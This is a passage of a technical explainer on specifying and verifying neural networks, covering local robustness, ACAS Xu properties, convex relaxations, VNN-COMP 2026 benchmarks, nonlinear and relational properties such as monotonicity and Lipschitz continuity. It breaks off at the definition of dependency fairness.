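# Specifying neural networks beyond convex input and output sets: relational, temporal and concept-based properties

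## What does a neural network verifier check?

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained neural network behaves correctly on every input in some set. Testing covers only a finite number of inputs, and a network that passes every test can still fail on an input that lies between two tested ones. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property, which is a precise statement that is either true or false of that network, and tries to prove the property or find an input on which it fails. A network's specification is the set of properties it has to satisfy.

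A sorting program can be specified completely by requiring its output to contain the input's items in order. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, considers complete specification an unrealistic aim for deep learning, because people use it for tasks that nobody can define mathematically, such as recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that anyone who could write down when a picture shows a dog would probably not need the network. Verifiers therefore check partial requirements. Most of those in the published work require every input from one simply shaped set to give an output in another such set. Other requirements fit that form badly. For instance, a lender's network should treat two applicants alike if they differ only in gender, and a controller should keep a vehicle safe for a whole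 journey.

### Networks as functions

To a verifier, a network is a function from vectors to vectors, that is, from lists of n real numbers to lists of m real numbers. A grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a vector of 784 brightness values, and a classifier for handwritten digits turns it into ten scores, one for each digit. The function is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a fixed vector b, and applies an activation function to the result. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer of a ReLU network thus computes

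ReLU(Wx + b),

with the ReLU applied to each entry separately, and the last layer usually omits it. Every ReLU is either active, when it passes its input on, or inactive, when it returns zero. As long as none of them switches, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The complete function is piecewise linear: many flat pieces that meet along creases.

We can rarely tell what function a network computes by looking at its weights. Bollig's notes contain a network with three ReLUs that computes the larger of two numbers exactly, as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). They also contain a network of the same shape with less tidy weights, which returns 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Each output is close to the larger number, but three samples don't show how large the error can be on other inputs.

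A still smaller network will serve as the running example:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), for x1 and x2 between 0 and 1.

Neither input is negative, so x1 + x2 is never negative and its ReLU always returns x1 + x2. The other ReLU depends on which input is larger.

- If x1 ≥ x2, it returns x1 − x2, and f = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2.
- If x1 < x2, it returns 0, and f = x1 + x2.

The formula f(x1, x2) = x2 + min(x1, x2) covers both cases. The output is 0 along the edge where x2 = 0 and reaches its maximum of 2 only at the corner (1, 1).

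### Boxes, half-spaces and polytopes

A few shapes recur in the input and output sets used to state properties. A half-space is the set of all points that satisfy one linear inequality, c1·x1 + … + cn·xn ≤ d. In the plane, it is a straight line and everything on one side of it. A polytope is an intersection of finitely many half-spaces, so its points satisfy several linear inequalities at once. A box is a polytope given by a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate. The unit square of the running example is a box. The part of the square where x1 ≥ x2 is a triangle, which is a polytope but not a box.

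All these sets are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it. A union of convex sets is often not convex. For example, the points of the unit square with x1 ≤ 0.2 or x1 ≥ 0.8 form two boxes, and the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) leaves the set between them. Convexity matters here mainly because it keeps the computations of a proof manageable.

### The search for a counterexample

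An input-output property consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of outputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

for all x in X, f(x) is in Y.

Researchers with a background in program verification express the same idea with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs, as in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025).

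X contains infinitely many points, so a verifier cannot test them all. Instead, it searches for a counterexample, a single x in X for which f(x) lies outside Y. This means finding values of x and y that satisfy three groups of constraints: x is in X, y equals f(x), and y is not in Y. If the verifier finds such values, the property is false. If it proves that the constraints contradict one another, the result is "unsatisfiable", which means that the property is true. A single problem of this kind is called a query. The files that teams exchange at VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, describe the counterexample rather than the desired behaviour (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

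For the running example, let X be the box with x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.5, and let Y contain all outputs up to 0.9. The input (1, 0.5) is a counterexample because it gives f = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is above 0.9. The property holds if the limit is raised to 1, because x2 + min(x1, x2) is at most 2·x2, which is at most 1.

Verifiers differ in how far one can rely on their answers. In the usage of Liu and colleagues, a verifier is sound if every property that it reports as true really is true. It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and every violation that it reports is real. Suppose that the task is to prove f ≥ 0 on the unit square. A cheap method carries only a lower and an upper bound through the network:

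1. x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU.
2. x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1.
3. The difference of the two ReLUs therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

Every true output is inside that range, so the method is sound, and it proves that f ≤ 2. It cannot prove that f ≥ 0, although this is true. The spurious −1 comes from combining the lowest value of x1 + x2, which occurs at (0, 0), with the highest value of x1 − x2, which occurs at (1, 0), even though no single input gives both. A complete verifier can prove that f ≥ 0 by splitting into the cases x1 ≥ x2, where f = 2·x2, and x1 < x2, where f = x1 + x2. Neither expression is negative for any allowed input.

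Splitting takes a lot of computation, because n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, even when linear inequalities describe both the inputs and the outputs sought. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly. In practice, a good verifier avoids most of the splits, and the competition's benchmarks now include an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

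A verifier that is sound in theory may not be sound when it runs on a computer. Katz and colleagues proved that the rules of their verifier, Reluplex, are sound and complete for exact arithmetic, but their implementation used floating-point numbers for speed, and they acknowledged that rounding errors remove the guarantee. Rounding errors also complicate scoring at VNN-COMP, where a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce its counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. Since 2026 they have required the input to lie in X exactly. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise another tool that reported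 a proof. Ladner and colleagues explain that applying a tolerance to the constraints themselves changes the problem, so one tool could prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed one, and both would count as right.

### Local robustness

The most studied property of neural networks is local robustness: the network's answer stays the same for all inputs close to one fixed input. It is popular partly because it needs no knowledge of the application. Take an image c to which a classifier gives the label i, and a small number ε. The two sets are

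X = { x : |x_k − c_k| ≤ ε for every pixel k }

Y = { y : y_i > y_j for every label j other than i }.

The input set X is a box around the image, with sides of length 2ε. The output set Y is an intersection of half-spaces, nine of them when there are ten digits. Albarghouthi's example uses 784-pixel images of digits, with brightness between 0 and 1, and sets ε to 0.1. A counterexample is an image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1 and some wrong digit scores at least as high as the right one. The violating outputs form a union of nine half-spaces, so a verifier can check the nine wrong digits one at a time.

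When the output is a number instead of a label, "the same answer" has to mean "nearly the same number". Cordeiro and colleagues require f(x) to be within δ of f(c) whenever x is within ε of c. In the running example, f(0.5, 0.5) = 1. If each input changes by at most 0.1, then x2 and min(x1, x2) each change by at most 0.1, so the output stays between 0.8 and 1.2. The network is therefore robust at this point for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. It is not robust for the same ε and δ = 0.1, since f(0.6, 0.6) = 1.2 gives a counterexample.

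### ACAS Xu and its property 3

The other standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues horizontal manoeuvre advice. Its developers had worked with a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size was a concern for certified avionics hardware, so they explored neural networks as a replacement. The prototype that Katz and colleagues examined has 45 networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers.

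Every network takes five inputs. Property 3 describes an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching, and it restricts all five.

| Input | Meaning | Values in property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the own heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians, about 3.4 degrees to either side |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the own heading | at least 3.10 radians (π would be exactly opposite) |
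| v_own | own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | at least 960 feet per second |

The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score, whereas image classifiers conventionally choose the class with the highest. Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score in the situation described in the table. This is a modest requirement, because at these speeds the aircraft close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second.

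With the upper limits of the input domain added, X is a box in five dimensions. The set Y is less simple. An output is acceptable if at least one of the four turns scores lower than "clear of conflict", which makes Y a union of four half-spaces, and this union is not convex. The forbidden outputs, however, form a polytope:

y_clear ≤ y_j for each of the four turns j.

A verifier searches for a forbidden output, which is easier when the forbidden outputs form a polytope. Liu and colleagues therefore allow Y, the set of permitted outputs, to be either a polytope or the complement of one.

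Katz and colleagues checked property 3 on 42 of the 45 networks and proved it for all 42, in a total of 28,156 seconds (nearly eight hours). Bak and Tran (2022) classify it as an open-loop property, meaning that it constrains the advice given in one situation. It does not establish whether an aircraft that follows the advice from moment to moment avoids the collision.

The Reluplex paper also tests local robustness at five arbitrary points on one of the networks. At one point, Reluplex found inputs with a different advisory for ε = 0.05 and above, and proved that there were none for 0.025 and below. At another, it proved robustness at every size tried, but the proof took 6 seconds for ε = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds for ε = 0.1. Large input sets were slow to check elsewhere too. Reluplex ran out of time on property 7, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large and covers almost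 the whole input domain.

Two of the ten ACAS Xu properties in the study were false. Property 8 requires a network whose previous advisory was "weak left" to either repeat that advisory or report "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large. The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but their behaviour was judged acceptable because they have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. A counterexample proves that a network violates a property, but somebody who knows the application still has to decide which of the two to change.

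## Why do most properties use convex input and output sets?

Local robustness and ACAS Xu property 3 come from different applications, but both start from a box of inputs and describe the outputs by linear inequalities. This pattern is so common that *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), a theoretical work on the difficulty of verification, includes it in the definition of the problem: given a network and two convex regions specified by linear inequalities, decide whether some input in the first region leads to an output in the second. Convex sets are common partly because verification algorithms work best on them. The usual file format and the annual competition also encourage their use. For images and text, another reason is that nobody knows how to write down the input set they really want.

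### Computing bounds on a convex set

Wong (2022), in *Verification*, turns a property into the problem of minimising a weighted sum of the network's outputs over all inputs that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. For local robustness, the weighted sum is y_i − y_j, the score of the right label minus the score of one wrong label. The property holds if the minimum is positive for every wrong label.

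If the network were a linear function, each of these problems would be a linear program, the problem of minimising a linear function over a polytope. Standard software solves linear programs with many thousands of variables. Convexity helps because if no nearby point is better than a given point, no point in the whole set is. Over a box, the solution needs no search, because each coordinate takes its lower bound if its coefficient is positive and its upper bound if it is negative. A box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, but finding the best one takes only 784 comparisons.

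This no longer holds when the network has ReLUs, because the graph of a ReLU has a kink and is not a convex set. Suppose a ReLU has output r and input z, where z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Wong describes three ways to handle this ReLU.

- The interval relaxation keeps only 0 ≤ r ≤ u and forgets how r depends on z.
- The triangle relaxation uses the smallest convex set around the kinked graph: r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).
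- An exact encoding adds a variable a that may only be 0 or 1, with r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a and r ≤ z − l·(1 − a). Setting a = 1 forces r = z, and setting a = 0 forces r = 0.

The running example shows the difference. Let x1 and x2 both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and suppose the task is to prove f ≥ 0.7. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the first ReLU is always active. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the second ReLU can be active or inactive. If r is the second ReLU's output, then f = x1 + x2 − r.

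1. Intervals put r between 0 and 0.2, which gives 0.6 ≤ f ≤ 1.2. This is not enough to prove f ≥ 0.7.
2. The triangle relaxation gives r ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.1, and therefore f ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.1. The smallest value of this expression on the box is 0.7, at (0.4, 0.4), so the proof just succeeds.
3. Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 gives f = 2·x2 in one case and f = x1 + x2 in the other. Both are at least 0.8, which proves f ≥ 0.7 with room to spare.

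The exact range is [0.8, 1.2], since f(0.4, 0.4) = 0.8 and f(0.6, 0.6) = 1.2. The triangle relaxation cannot prove a slightly stronger property, such as f ≥ 0.75, without the split. Splitting also depends on the linear expressions. In the case x1 ≥ x2, the lower bound rises above 0.6 only after substituting r = x1 − x2 and simplifying, because plain intervals still allow r to be 0.2 while x1 + x2 is 0.8.

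The line x1 = x2 cuts the square into two triangles. Both are polytopes, so a verifier can apply the same methods to each and split again wherever the bounds are too weak. This procedure is called branch and bound, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes combining it with linear bounds as the most effective current approach.

The results of VNN-COMP 2026 are consistent with this. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 violations among the 3,373 queries of the regular track. SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, found nearly as many violations (1,007) but proved only 544 properties. Part of the gap may be due to hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

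Verification is NP-complete even when the input and output sets are polytopes, but convex sets confine the difficulty to the network. If the input set were nonconvex, a verifier would also have to split it into convex pieces.

### How far convexity reaches

A convex input set does not guarantee a convex output set. The running example has a single output, so its outputs on a box always fill an interval, which is convex. But a network that output the example's two hidden values, x1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2), could turn a convex set into a bent line. If x2 is fixed at 0.5 and x1 increases from 0.4 to 0.6, the pair of values moves from (0.9, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1.1, 0.1). The midpoint between the two ends is (1, 0.05), which no input on this segment produces. Verifiers enclose such an output set in a larger convex set or cut it into convex pieces.

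Convexity and linearity are also separate requirements. A disc is convex, but describing it takes a quadratic inequality. The union of two separate boxes is not convex, even though linear inequalities describe each box. Linearity matters more for exact answers, because verification can be exact when the network and the input and output constraints are piecewise linear, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes. The preference for linear constraints has also influenced how researchers define robustness. Liu and colleagues explain that researchers commonly measure the distance between two inputs by the largest change in any coordinate, or by the sum of the absolute changes, because both lead to linear constraints. Straight-line distance would give a ball, which requires a quadratic constraint.

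Verifiers can handle unions of polytopes without new theory. If the input set is a union of k polytopes and the forbidden output set is a union of m polytopes, a verifier can search for a counterexample with k·m queries, one for each pair. The competition's rules allow such unions for both inputs and outputs. Liu and colleagues note that a finite union of polytopes can approximate any closed and bounded region to any desired accuracy, so in principle the restriction to polytopes loses little generality.

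In practice, there can be too many pieces. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that means "yes" at 0 and "no" at 1. The correct input set contains only these two points, but each alternative of this kind greatly increases the computation needed for verification. Twenty such inputs would have 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million. People therefore usually allow the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the verifier may then return a counterexample with the value 0.97, which means nothing in the application.

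Robustness has a convex set of safe outputs and a union of violating sets, while ACAS Xu property 3 has the reverse. A proof of property 3 therefore cannot always treat the four turns separately, because a left turn may score better than "clear of conflict" in one part of the input box and a right turn in another. Liu and colleagues note that optimisation-based methods usually encode the forbidden outputs rather than the safe ones, and the forbidden outputs must then form a convex set.

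### What the format and the competition favour

The standard query format, VNN-LIB, grew out of the same interests. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) points out that its designers had local robustness in mind. In the paper's formula for a VNN-LIB property, the property bounds every input and output and may require one output to be lower than certain others. The competition also accepts unions, but until 2026 a property still had to consist of linear constraints on a single run of one network. A second version of the format, released that year, removes several of these limits.

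A shared format lets the organisers run many tools on the same problems, and it gives developers a reason to focus on the problems it can express. Each benchmark is worth up to 100 points and enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. In 2026, all four benchmarks that existed only in the new format went to the extended track, whose ranking lists six of the thirteen tools. A team that wants points has to handle the established form first, although no rule favours convex sets.

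Researchers sometimes change an application so that verifiers can handle it more easily. NN4Sys, a benchmark from computer systems, includes learned indexes, which are networks that predict where a database stores a record. The original design is a tree in which a first network selects which second network to use. Verifiers could not conveniently handle the selection step, so NN4Sys replaces the tree with a single larger network. A proof about this network does not apply to the original tree.

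The following table groups all 30 VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks by property type, based on the descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

| What the property requires | Benchmarks | Queries | Parameters per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image keeps its label, or a detector still finds the object, throughout a box of pixel values | CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, ViT, CORA, MetaRoom, Yolo, Challenging Certified Training, Traffic Signs, VGGNet16 | 1,075 | 68,000 to 138 million |
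| A sentence keeps its label throughout a box of number vectors | safeNLP | 1,080 | 4,000 |
| Outputs or advice stay acceptable for given ranges of measurements; some queries concern monotonicity | ACAS Xu, NN4Sys, Collins RUL | 442 | 13,000 to 37 million |
| A constraint computed inside the network holds | LinearizeNN, ml4acopf | 129 | 4,000 to 680,000 |
| A network behaves correctly on the images of an attached generative model | cGAN, Dist Shift | 93 | 342,000 to 68 million |
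| A certificate for a control system is valid | cersyve, LSNC-ReLU | 92 | 275 to 4,000 |
| Artificial or deliberately hardened problems for testing verifiers | SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, TLL Verify Bench, Relusplitter | 312 | 100 to 67 million |
| No description yet; new format only | Adaptive cruise control, isomorphic ACAS Xu, monotonic ACAS Xu, smart turn | 200 | not stated |
| No description yet | MalBeWare, CCTSDB, Collins Aerospace | 195 | 100,000 to 1.8 million |

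The first two rows contain 2,155 of the 3,618 queries, or about 60 per cent. They all test whether a classification or detection stays the same under every change within a box. Half of these queries come from safeNLP, so the share is lower when counted by benchmark, at ten out of thirty. The network sizes in the first row leave out two benchmarks, because the competition's overview gives no size for the certified-training networks and its entry for Yolo seems to repeat figures from NN4Sys. The largest networks are mostly used for robustness and artificial problems, while the control certificates use very small ones.

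### Realistic inputs have no formula

The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can define a meaningful box by setting limits for each. A requirement for a pedestrian detector would have to begin "for every picture of a pedestrian", and nobody has a formula for that set. Alberti and colleagues see this as the main reason the field focuses on local robustness. In their view, requirements on what a network should do with images or text are often impractical to write down, whereas robustness is always well defined.

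Cordeiro and colleagues use "data manifold" to mean the inputs that a network will receive in operation. These are usually a small part of the input space, and there is no reason to require any particular behaviour outside them. But in most cases the data manifold has no precise mathematical definition. The common substitute is a union of small regions around the training examples, which may number in the thousands or the hundreds of millions.

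Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) faced the same obstacle in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*. They wanted to verify their properties for all "reasonable" inputs but could not say what a reasonable input to a digit recogniser would be. They therefore placed a box around each test image, assuming that anything close to a valid input is also reasonable.

Such a box is too large in some directions and too small in others. If each pixel in an image of a white digit on a black background can change by at most 0.1, the box contains the digit with many patterns of faint noise that no scanner is likely to produce. But it leaves out the same digit moved one pixel to the side, because the move changes pixels at the edge of a stroke by almost 1.

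The MetaRoom benchmark starts from a realistic change, in which a camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre while a network recognises objects in a room. A single number describes this movement, but the property uses a box in 5,376 dimensions, bounded by the lowest and highest value that each pixel reaches during the movement. The box contains all the real camera images, so a proof covers them. It also contains other images, so a counterexample may be a picture that the camera could not take from any position.

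safeNLP does something similar with language. Its proposers reword a sentence without changing its meaning, turn every version into a vector of 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box around these vectors. The network has to give the same label everywhere in the box. One of the data sets contains questions by which users try to find out whether they are talking to a machine, where a wrong label could lead a chatbot to deny what it is. A proof covers all the rewordings used to build the box, but another sentence with the same meaning may fall outside it.

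### Moving the constraint into the network

A property that the format cannot express can sometimes be encoded in the network instead. Verification often uses a mild form of this encoding even for robustness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds a final layer that subtracts each label's score from the correct label's score, so the verifier only has to check the signs of the differences.

LinearizeNN uses the same idea for a relation between inputs and outputs. The benchmark concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its proposers had approximated this controller by simpler linear models, each valid in one region of the input space, and wanted to prove that the approximation is good. For an input x in a given region, the controller's output should satisfy

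A·x + b + lower margin ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + upper margin.

The permitted outputs depend on x, so there is no single output set Y to give to the verifier. The solution was to add a connection that carries x around the network to its output, and a linear layer that combines x with f(x). The constraint then becomes a fixed bound on the outputs of the enlarged network.

The running example allows a small version of this. The property f(x1, x2) ≤ 2·x2 also relates the output to the input. Define a new network

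g(x1, x2) = f(x1, x2) − 2·x2,

and the property becomes g ≤ 0, with a fixed half-line as its output set. With r again standing for ReLU(x1 − x2), g = x1 − x2 − r. Since r is at least x1 − x2, the property holds. Separate intervals for f and x2 would not have proved it on the box from 0.4 to 0.6, because they allow g to be as high as 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

The networks in the ml4acopf benchmark predict solutions to the AC optimal power flow problem, which is about how to run an electricity grid within its physical limits. The four kinds of constraint are that the power flowing into and out of each node has to balance, and that transmission lines, generators and voltages have to stay within their limits. Some of these formulas contain sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express, so the proposers attached a second component to the predictor that calculates how badly each constraint is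 violated. The property is then again a box of inputs, in which electricity demand varies around a known case, and a simple bound on the outputs, which requires the violation to stay below a tolerance.

The verifier still has to find bounds for the nonlinear formulas after they move from the property to the network. Moving them also makes the query harder to read. In ml4acopf, for example, the query file sets a limit on a number, and a reader has to inspect the network to find out what that number measures. An error in the attached component would change the property without changing the query file.

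### An early treatment of nonlinear properties

In 2019, before the first competition, Qin and colleagues had instead extended the verifier and left the network unchanged. Most earlier work required a linear function of the outputs to stay below zero. Their verifier allowed any function F(x, y) of inputs and outputs for which one can efficiently compute a convex set that contains all its possible values. They called such properties convex-relaxable. The verifier relaxes F in the same way as the ReLUs and solves one convex optimisation problem. The method is sound but incomplete.

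They tried it on three tasks.

**Similar labels.** A classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat does less harm than one that mistakes a tree for a car. Qin and colleagues took distances between the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, from the dictionary database WordNet. The average distance between the true label and the predicted one, weighted by the classifier's probabilities, had to stay below 0.23. These probabilities are proportional to exp(y_j), the exponential of each label's score. Multiplying by their common denominator turns the property into

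Σ_j exp(y_j)·(d_j − 0.23) ≤ 0,

where d_j is the distance from the true label to label j. Once the verifier knows bounds for y_j, it can enclose the exponential curve between the curve itself and the straight line that joins its end points.

An accounting system reads handwritten digits and adds them up. For two digits, the expected error of the sum had to be at most 1.

A network that predicts the next state of a pendulum with friction must not predict a state with more energy than the current one. This requirement is a quadratic inequality between the network's input and output.

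To measure how much the relaxation loses, Qin and colleagues compared the share of test examples with a proof to the share for which a gradient-based search found no counterexample. The share that actually satisfies the property lies between the two. For similar labels, the gap stayed below 0.9 per cent for pixel changes of up to 6/255. For sums of digits, it was below 1.5 per cent at 2/255 but grew to about 13 per cent at 6/255, and they suspected that the product of probabilities in the formula was the cause. The pendulum has only three state variables, so they could also check its property at every point on a fine grid of 239,000 points. At a radius of 0.02, the grid check confirmed the property in the region around 73.98 per cent of the test points. The relaxation confirmed it for around 70.00 per cent, in roughly a tenth of the time.

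The gap also widened for the pendulum at larger radii, partly because looser bounds on the network increase the error from relaxing a square in the property. For y between l and u, the straight line above the curve y² overestimates it by up to (u − l)²/4. If y lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the error is at most 0.04. With the looser range of 0.6 to 1.2 that interval bounds gave in the running example, it can reach 0.09.

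The most persuasive result concerns two pendulum models that were indistinguishable on test data. The energy property could be proved for regions of radius 0.06 around 64.16 per cent of the test points for one model and 34.53 per cent for the other. Qin and colleagues then had both models predict 200 steps in a row. The first followed the true motion closely and came to rest, while the second kept swinging. This is a single comparison, and the better model was trained with an extra penalty for energy errors, but the property did reveal a defect that ordinary accuracy had not shown.

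### Comparison, time and meaning

All the properties so far, including those with extra layers or nonlinear formulas, constrain one run of a network at a time. Such a property cannot express the requirement that raising x2 must never lower the output. Every constant network meets this requirement, whatever its constant, so a property that constrains each input separately would have to allow every output at every input, and it would rule out nothing. The same argument applies to global robustness, which requires close outputs for any two close inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also distinguishes global robustness from local robustness, because global robustness relates several runs to one another.

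Temporal properties are difficult for a different reason. A controller's output changes the vehicle's state, which determines the controller's next input, so a proof about one step does not establish where the vehicle will be after a hundred. The two benchmarks on control certificates reduce the question to conditions on single steps, but they need an additional function that someone must first find or train.

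When a network's inputs are raw numbers such as pixel values, a property defined on them doesn't describe what the inputs represent. For example, a proof that a pedestrian detector tolerates a change of 1/255 in every pixel gives no assurance about the same street in the rain, because rain changes many pixels by far more than that.

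## What can be said by comparing several runs of a network?

If a lender's network rejects an applicant, the rejection alone does not show whether the network discriminates, because a fair network might reject the same person. Showing discrimination requires a second run in which changing only the applicant's gender changes the answer. Computer security has similar requirements. A program leaks a secret if two runs that differ only in the secret produce different public outputs, even though each run may look harmless by itself. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave these requirements a common definition, which researchers later applied to neural networks.

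### Properties of sets of runs

Clarkson and Schneider describe a run of a program as a trace, which is a sequence of states, and a system as the set T of all traces that it can produce. A trace property is a set P of permitted traces. A system satisfies it if all its traces are permitted:

T ⊆ P.

For example, "the system never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because anyone can judge each trace without looking at the others. A hyperproperty H is a set of permitted systems, and therefore a set of sets of traces. A system satisfies it if its whole set of traces is a member:

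T ∈ H.

One example of a hyperproperty is a limit of one second on the mean response time over all executions. Whether one slow execution is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Every trace property P corresponds to a hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P, so hyperproperties can express everything that trace properties can.

Runs of a feed-forward network are simpler than runs of a program. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* that the input determines the whole run. For most purposes, a run is therefore a pair (x, f(x)), and the system is the set of all such pairs.

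Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, give a definition made for networks. It compares a fixed number v of runs. A set X contains the v-tuples of inputs to compare, and a set Y contains the acceptable combinations of inputs and outputs. The network satisfies the hyperproperty if

for all (x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵛ⁾) in X, the tuple (x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵛ⁾, f(x⁽¹⁾), …, f(x⁽ᵛ⁾)) is in Y.

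This differs from an input-output property in two ways. First, X can relate the inputs, for instance by admitting only pairs that are close together. Second, Y contains inputs as well as outputs, so the permitted difference between two outputs can depend on the difference between their inputs.

Boetius and Leue explain that a requirement on the whole input domain has no fixed reference point, unlike local robustness. If two images are close together but receive different classes, the pair is a counterexample, even though neither classification is wrong by itself.

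### How many runs a violation takes

A hyperproperty is k-safety if at most k runs are always enough to demonstrate a violation. More exactly, if a system violates the hyperproperty, we can choose at most k finite pieces of its traces such that any other system containing them also violates it. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate this with a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. If the system must never reveal all k shares across its runs, and each run reveals one, then k runs can prove a violation but fewer cannot.

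Local robustness and the ACAS Xu properties are 1-safety, which is another name for ordinary safety. Most of the comparisons in this literature are 2-safety. An example that needs three runs is the requirement of diminishing returns, or concavity:

f((x + x′)/2) ≥ (f(x) + f(x′))/2 for all x and x′.

Three runs, at two inputs and their midpoint, can show that a network's function is not concave. Two runs at different inputs cannot, because some linear function passes through both, and linear functions are concave. The running example is concave, since x2 + min(x1, x2) is the smaller of the two linear functions x1 + x2 and 2·x2.

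Some hyperproperties are not k-safety properties for any k. For instance, the average output of the running example over the unit square is 5/6, which violates a specification that requires an average of at least 0.9. No finite list of input-output pairs can demonstrate this violation, because another function could agree with all of them and still meet the requirement by being larger elsewhere. Boetius and Leue's definition excludes such requirements because it always compares a fixed number of runs.

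Clarkson and Schneider prove that a k-safety hyperproperty of one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of that system run side by side, which offers a way to verify it with existing tools.

### Monotonicity and Lipschitz continuity

A network is monotone in input i if raising that input, while all others stay the same, never lowers the output:

for all x, x′ in the domain: if x′_i ≥ x_i and x′_k = x_k for every k ≠ i, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).

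The running example is monotone in both inputs, but this is not obvious from its original formula, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), because raising x1 can increase both terms and the second is subtracted. It is easier to see from the form f = x2 + min(x1, x2). Raising x1 leaves the first term unchanged and cannot lower the minimum, while raising x2 increases the first term and cannot lower the minimum. The output stays constant when x1 rises in the region x1 ≥ x2.

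A small change of weights destroys this. The network

ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 − x2)

returns 1 for (0.5, 0.5) and 0.5 for (1, 0.5). The counterexample consists of both inputs.

It is easy to forget that monotonicity in one input requires the other inputs to stay fixed. Boetius and Leue's formula for monotonicity compares all pairs with x′_i ≥ x_i and lets the other coordinates vary freely. (Their version requires that the output not rise, but the same problem occurs in either direction.) If two inputs agree in coordinate i, this formula applies to them in both directions, so their outputs must be equal and the output can depend only on input i. The running example fails the corresponding requirement for x2, because (1, 0.5) gives 1 and (0, 0.6) gives only 0.6. A verifier could correctly report this pair as a violation of the formula, but the pair is not evidence against monotonicity in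 the usual sense, because x1 also changes. The formula can be corrected by requiring the two inputs to agree in every coordinate except i.

Lipschitz continuity limits how steep a function can be. If ‖x − x′‖ stands for the largest difference in any coordinate, a network with a single output has Lipschitz constant K if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in the domain.

The argument that proved the running example robust at (0.5, 0.5) applies at every point and to changes of any size, so K = 2 works. No smaller constant does, because going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output from 0 to 2. An output difference of 0.5 is allowed for inputs 0.3 apart but not for inputs 0.1 apart, so the acceptable outputs here depend on the inputs. Boetius and Leue note that many architectures are always Lipschitz continuous for some K, so the informative question is how large K has to be.

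### Dependency fairness and equivalence

Write an input as (s, z), where s is a protected attribute such as gender and z contains everything else. Dependency fairness requires that changing only the protected attribute does not change the decision:

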